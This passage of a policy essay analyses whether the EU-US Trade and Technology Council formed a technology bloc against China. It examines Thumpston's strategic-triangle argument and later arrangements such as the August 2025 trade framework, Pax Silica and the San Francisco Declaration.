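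The EU and the United States aligned most closely on Russia. After the invasion of Ukraine, EU governments adopted common export bans as sanctions, which bound all 27 members and left fewer decisions to national licensing authorities. They have never imposed such bans on China. Even on Russia, cooperation depended on which administration was in office in Washington. When the EU adopted its sixteenth package of sanctions in February 2025, the United States announced no new measures.

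The TTC set up two semiconductor mechanisms in December 2022. The first was an early warning system through which officials alerted each other to possible supply chain disruptions. Institut Montaigne reports that it was already proving valuable for monitoring gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips and other electronics. China is the dominant producer of gallium and a leading producer of germanium, and from August 2023 it required export licences for both. The second was a transparency mechanism through which each side told the other about its chip subsidies. This had at least as much to do with transatlantic competition as with China, because the EU and US were both paying companies to build factories and neither wanted a subsidy race.

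The exchange gave the Commission more information than it could have obtained with its own powers. "We've learned more from the United States than from our own companies," one European official told Institut Montaigne, explaining that American authorities can compel firms to share such information. The interviewees had worked on the TTC, so they had some reason to speak well of it. They credited the early warning system with better information, a smaller achievement than preventing a shortage.

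### Trust in suppliers and trust in rules

Trusted technology is technology that buyers accept because of who supplies it or which rules and values it follows, as well as how it performs. Judging the supplier and judging compliance with rules can lead to different decisions. A government that judges suppliers considers who owns a company and whether a foreign state could force it to spy or cut off service. Laboratory tests of the equipment cannot settle this, because the supplier could change the software later. If a government judges by rules, any company can in principle qualify by meeting published requirements, such as security standards or limits on bias.

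Huawei is the standard example of a distrusted supplier. In 2020 the EU's members and the Commission agreed on guidance for restricting "high-risk" suppliers in 5G networks, without naming a company or country. Many governments applied it slowly, and in January 2026 the Commission proposed to make restrictions binding. Reiners notes that European telecoms operators are resisting the removal of Huawei equipment because it would be costly and leave them dependent on expensive European vendors.

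Basing trust in technology on rules can create problems for American companies. Institut Montaigne found that American officials in the TTC's working group on data and platforms at first saw the EU's laws on large online platforms mainly as trade barriers. They later accepted that the laws served some shared goals, such as protecting children. The institute expected renewed friction under Trump because his administration opposed regulation.

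The same paper describes how governments could combine the two kinds of trust by agreeing on criteria other than price and creating a shared market for "trusted goods" in telecoms and energy. The criteria could avoid naming any country and still exclude most Chinese suppliers.

### AI, standards and 6G

The TTC framed its AI work in terms of trust in rules, and its texts referred to China much less often than American officials did when explaining those texts.

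The AI principles that the US and EU agreed at Pittsburgh in 2021 were about both China and the risks of AI. The two sides committed themselves to "innovative and trustworthy" AI that respects human rights and democratic values, and warned that AI could threaten fundamental freedoms if governments or companies developed it irresponsibly or misused it. That warning applied to American and European companies too. Their criticism of authoritarian governments for social scoring pointed to China, although specialists had by then noted that China's "social credit" schemes relied far more on blacklists and official records than on AI. The EU's AI Act later banned social scoring, including by European authorities.

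In December 2022 the EU and US published the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022), which concerns the risks of AI and opens with a call for "scalable, science-based methods". According to the European Commission's *TTC Working Group 1* (2023), a note on a meeting with interested groups, officials planned to agree on shared terms, exchange expertise, assess risks continuously and eventually build a common hub of metrics and methods. They drew on American, European and OECD documents on AI.

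American officials also had geopolitical reasons for wanting the AI roadmap. Reuters' *U.S., EU plan AI road map at upcoming trade, technology council meeting* (2022) reports that Marisa Lago, the US undersecretary of commerce for international trade, announced it at a business event in November 2022. In remarks carried by Rappler, she said she expected the subject to become more important as "more authoritarian regimes are taking a very different approach" to security and risk. This was one senior official's justification for the work, and it does not make methods for measuring bias or reliability a policy on China.

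The shared terminology had even less to do with China. Officials published a list of 65 AI terms in May 2023 and revised it in 2024. Legal duties can depend on how such terms are defined. In *The consumer perspective on the joint EU US roadmap on AI* (2023), consumer advocates feared that a narrow transatlantic definition of "bias" might leave out forms of discrimination that concern the EU, and influence the AI Act before legislators had finished it. They wanted legislators to define such concepts. Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, had the opposite worry, that the TTC would have limited influence because it was non-binding.

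Cooperation in international standards bodies was more closely connected with China. These bodies agree on technical specifications that manufacturers worldwide follow, and companies whose proposals are adopted gain licensing income and a head start. Chinese firms had proposed standards for facial recognition, among other things. From 2022, American and European officials ran a system for alerting each other to such developments. The TTC itself did not write AI standards, as officials stressed when they presented the roadmap. The standard that participants remember as a success was for charging electric trucks and buses, and it drew on a protocol from a consortium that German carmakers had started.

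In 2021 ministers asked officials in the telecoms security group to work with industry and consider a common vision for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. By their 2024 meeting in Leuven, they had agreed on a vision and on joint research funding. The texts do not mention Huawei or China, but after the dispute over 5G both sides had reason to want a choice of non-Chinese suppliers before operators began to build 6G networks. The 6G work was thus mainly about trust in suppliers and had little to do with the risks of AI.

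## Whether the Council was a technological bloc against China

A group of states is a technological bloc if its members apply common rules to outsiders, have specific obligations to one another, and face consequences for departing from the group's policy. The United States and the EU can both want non-Chinese suppliers for 6G without forming such a bloc.

The best historical example of a technological bloc is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to communist states from 1950 to 1994. CoCom had no treaty behind it, but its members kept common lists of embargoed goods, and a single member could block an exception for another's exporter. When Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, broke the rules by secretly selling the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, the US Congress banned imports of its products for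 three years. Since CoCom was informal too, the TTC's lack of legal force does not settle whether it was a bloc.

On China, however, the TTC met none of the three conditions. Ministers never agreed a list of goods to withhold from Chinese buyers. They promised to warn each other of chip shortages and disclose their chip subsidies, but these obligations did not limit what either side could sell to China. Neither side faced a penalty for acting alone. When several EU governments wanted China's name removed from a sentence in the Luleå statement, Washington accepted the deletion. When the Biden administration issued its worldwide AI chip rule without first reaching agreement in the TTC, the EU had no remedy through the Council. The two sides came closer to acting as a bloc on Russia, though each imposed its restrictions under its own law.

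### Thumpston's strategic triangle

Thumpston argues in *US-EU economic binding within a strategic triangle with China*, published in *St Antony's International Review*, that the TTC owed its existence to a rival, China. A forum can have such an origin without being a bloc. He borrows the idea of a "strategic triangle" from the political scientist Lowell Dittmer, who developed it to explain relations between the United States, the Soviet Union and China during the Cold War. In such a triangle, the way any two powers treat each other depends on their relations with the third. Each power must also be important enough that changing sides would upset the balance.

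Thumpston puts the EU in the Soviet Union's place. He concedes that the EU is not fully sovereign and lacks much of a state's power, but argues that it controls its own trade policy and has a large enough economy to matter. He also limits his argument to economics and technology. This defence works better for tariffs than for export controls, which national governments administer. Thumpston doubts that any single European country could shift the balance by changing sides, but the Netherlands arguably could in chipmaking equipment, because of ASML.

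Thumpston's second concept is "binding", or drawing an ally closer because of a third power. The opposite tactic, "wedging", is an attempt to split a rival alliance. A state can bind an ally with rewards or threats. Thumpston classes the TTC as reward binding, along with the earlier meetings of American, European and Japanese trade ministers.

To support this, he analyses the themes of official documents. He compares American and European complaints about China with the results of eight three-way meetings between 2017 and 2021 and of the six TTC meetings. The overlap is obvious in the three-way meetings. For the TTC, he points to similarities between its agenda and the sectors covered by Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan for advanced manufacturing.

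Thumpston concludes that neither forum was likely to have emerged without China, and gives three reasons:

- Their subjects matched long-standing concerns about Chinese state capitalism and technological progress.
- The United States was taking openly anti-Chinese measures at the same time. One was the Clean Network, a campaign to limit Chinese involvement in other countries' telecoms networks. Another was its effort to restrict Dutch and Japanese sales of chip technology to China.
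- Trade relations between the EU and the United States were often bad, so cooperation needed a strategic motive. Without China, he suggests, Washington would probably have seen the EU as its main economic rival.

The first reason is much stronger for the three-way meetings than for the TTC. Thumpston's table of TTC results includes a charging standard for heavy electric vehicles and a catalogue of good practice in green public procurement. Both would be useful even if China had no technology industry. The table also omits some of the best evidence for his case, the passages on rare earths and medical devices in which ministers named China.

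The second reason can also support the opposite conclusion. Washington pursued its most important measures against Chinese technology outside the TTC, which suggests that it did not see the council as its main tool for them.

### European motives and the missing name

Thumpston presents the United States as the power that did the binding, but he does not mention that Brussels proposed the TTC, which complicates his account. After the disputes of Trump's first term, bad relations with Washington were a reason to create the forum regardless of China, which weakens his third reason. His argument is stronger for the American side. Competition with China probably helped persuade the Biden administration to accept the idea, although the administration's general preference for working with allies would also explain the decision.

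Thumpston says that the EU actively chose to move closer to the United States when it could in theory have moved towards China. He connects this choice with "strategic autonomy", the EU's aim of being able to act independently in important areas. If either ally can bind the other, it matters less who made the first proposal. But this version of the theory also explains less, because Brussels may have wanted to bind Washington mainly to protect European exporters from American tariffs. In that case, China was not the essential third power.

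Thumpston also considers "hedging", or keeping options open with both powers. He sees a strong element of it in the three-way meetings, since the EU was quarrelling with Trump while its economic ties with China deepened. He finds it less obvious in the TTC, because relations with Biden were calmer and the EU had tightened its own rules on investment and competition by then.

The dates fit this distinction poorly, and hedging seems to describe the TTC's origins better than Thumpston allows. European officials first suggested the TTC while Trump was in office, and the EU concluded its investment agreement with China four weeks after formally proposing the TTC. Binding better describes the later meetings, which took place after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had drawn the allies together and European opinion of China had worsened. Thumpston also writes that Chinese investment in the EU reached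 new peaks during Trump's first term, but his introduction dates the peak to 2016, before Trump took office.

The documents' omission of China's name is less of a problem for Thumpston, who treats it as a European convention, adopted in the three-way meetings, of discussing state capitalism in general terms. But the omission limits what his method can prove. A reader who already believes that "non-market practices" means China will find China throughout the documents, and the phrase alone cannot show how much each government had agreed to do about China.

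### Useful exchanges without binding results

Institut Montaigne agrees that the TTC implicitly aimed to align American and European approaches to China, but finds that it struggled to produce binding outcomes or lasting institutional alignment. The institute values the council mainly as an experiment in connecting talks between politicians with the work of technical officials.

This verdict is partly compatible with Thumpston's argument. He explains why governments created the forum, while the French institute assesses what they got from it, and governments can share a motive without agreeing on a policy. But Thumpston also claims that the two sides became more aligned in their "collective stances and actions", and his evidence is much stronger for stances than for actions. His table of results consists largely of principles, roadmaps, terminology and arrangements for exchanging information.

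In early 2025 Europeans discovered how little the Council protected them. Šefčovič and Björn Seibert, von der Leyen's head of cabinet, visited Washington on 25 March, reportedly with an offer to abolish tariffs on all industrial goods traded between the EU and the US. Institut Montaigne reports that they could not get a meeting with Mike Waltz, the national security adviser. "With Trump, we have neither a clear China policy nor any regard for allies," one European participant in the TTC told the institute. Thumpston suggests calling this behaviour "self-wedging", meaning that Washington was splitting its own alliance. The EU had no TTC commitment it could invoke in response.

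Institut Montaigne recommends replacing "overburdened political formats" with regular technical talks between regulators and agencies on subjects such as semiconductors, export controls, liquefied natural gas and green hydrogen. It also wants the EU to share economic intelligence with Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. The technical talks would preserve the part of the TTC that participants found most useful, but technical officials cannot decide whether ASML may sell a machine to a Chinese factory. Any new format would have to refer such disputes to politicians.

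### The August 2025 framework

In April 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and its allies could "approach China as a group" after reaching trade deals. The EU got its deal that summer. In a joint statement on 21 August, the United States agreed to cap its tariffs on most European goods at 15%, and the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres.

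The chip purchases came with a security condition. The EU planned to adopt and maintain technology security requirements in line with American ones, to prevent leakage to "destinations of concern". The United States would try to facilitate chip exports once those requirements were in place. The two sides did not name China, but they also promised complementary action on third parties' non-market policies, and cooperation on investment reviews, export controls and other countries' restrictions on critical minerals.

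On paper, the framework is closer to a bloc than anything the TTC produced. At Pittsburgh the two sides had sought to make their controls converge, whereas in the framework the EU agreed to move towards the American standard. Complying gave the EU easier access to chips, and it had reason to fear higher tariffs if the deal collapsed.

But in the framework, the EU only said what it "intends" and "plans" to do, and the United States accepted almost no limits on its own dealings with China. Four months later, Trump approved the H200 sales to China. Washington could change the standard that Europeans had said they would follow, whereas CoCom's members could hold one another to a common list.

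### The EU joins Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative covering critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure, in December 2025. *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, lists seven original signatories of the initiative's declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories.

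*Pax Silica*, a Spanish analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as founders, and lists the EU as a guest, along with Taiwan, Canada and the OECD. ITIF's list is more likely to be right about the Netherlands. The Dutch announced their participation only at the Washington summit in June 2026, along with Germany and Greece, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

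Finland and Sweden had joined Pax Silica before the summit. The Elcano Royal Institute argues that American strategists find a fragmented Europe easier to manage, and that the lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy weakens the EU's bargaining position. The way Europeans joined Pax Silica gives this argument some support. The Commission co-chaired the TTC on behalf of all 27 members, whereas in Pax Silica the EU is one of many participants, alongside some of its own member states. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), a report on the summit, names five EU countries among the participants, but not France.

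France was among the strongest critics of Pax Silica. According to Euronews, whose reporting Tao summarises, the French described it as an attempt to "colonize Europe" and thought it conflicted with the EU's policy of reducing its dependence on foreign technology, including American technology. France did not prevent EU approval, and the Commission signed for the Union in June. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the Commission promised more secure supply chains and new opportunities for European business, and confirmed that the declaration was not legally binding.

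Ding Chun, who directs the Center for European Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, made a similar argument to the French one, telling the Global Times that Europe might have to accept American rules that apply beyond US borders and buy more American technology. Both are plausible, given the MATCH Act and the $40 billion in chips. But the EU had announced the chip purchases before Pax Silica existed, and Congress can extend American controls to ASML whether or not the Netherlands has signed a declaration. Membership in Pax Silica did not create Europe's dependence on the United States, though it may make governments more hesitant to challenge that dependence.

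### The San Francisco Declaration

In November 2026 Washington tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported on 12 November that EU governments objected to vague definitions, possible limits on their regulatory autonomy and the term "superintelligence". The dispute over terminology probably stems from an American executive order of September 2026 that required federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", a term usually used elsewhere for AI far more capable than humans.

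Three days later, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) and 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), both citing the State Department, list the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Neither the EU nor any of its member states signed.

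The Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign within days, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网. On 25 November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still counted only the United States and nine other signatories. The European signatures may have been late, or the Chinese newspaper may have repeated the original number.

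The signatories agreed to cooperate against economic coercion, supply disruptions and non-market practices, much the same complaints as in the TTC statements. Their definitions cover far more than chips: "sensitive technology" includes raw materials and the means of production, and "critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy systems and digital platforms. Including platforms may partly explain the European worry about autonomy, since the EU regulates large online platforms under laws that the US government has often attacked. The Pittsburgh statement had explicitly protected that autonomy.

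This declaration does not name China either, as Bureaucracy Times notes. European caution cannot fully explain the convention of leaving China out, because Washington led the drafting and no European Union government signed at the outset. The omission also does not show that China was unimportant, since the Financial Times, according to 观察者网, described the agreement as another American attempt to reduce dependence on supply chains under Chinese control, especially for rare earths.

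The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration have not formed a bloc by the standard of CoCom. They proposed five working groups but adopted no common control list and no binding limits on exports to China. The United States has offered some material incentives. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. In August it invited bids for a cargo-checking system, starting in Panama, that would speed qualifying shipments through customs. If such a system spread, suppliers outside the trusted group could face slower trade, which would be a practical form of exclusion. Bureaucracy Times found no confirmation by mid-November that the department had chosen a contractor, and could not establish how much of the fund the department had spent.

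Beijing already describes the group as exclusive. On 16 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed circles and ideological dividing lines. Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain" and predicted that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the signatories' companies of markets. The warning about costs is plausible, since new mines and factories outside China will often be more expensive than existing Chinese suppliers. But China's licensing of rare earth exports has given governments a reason to pay more for alternatives.
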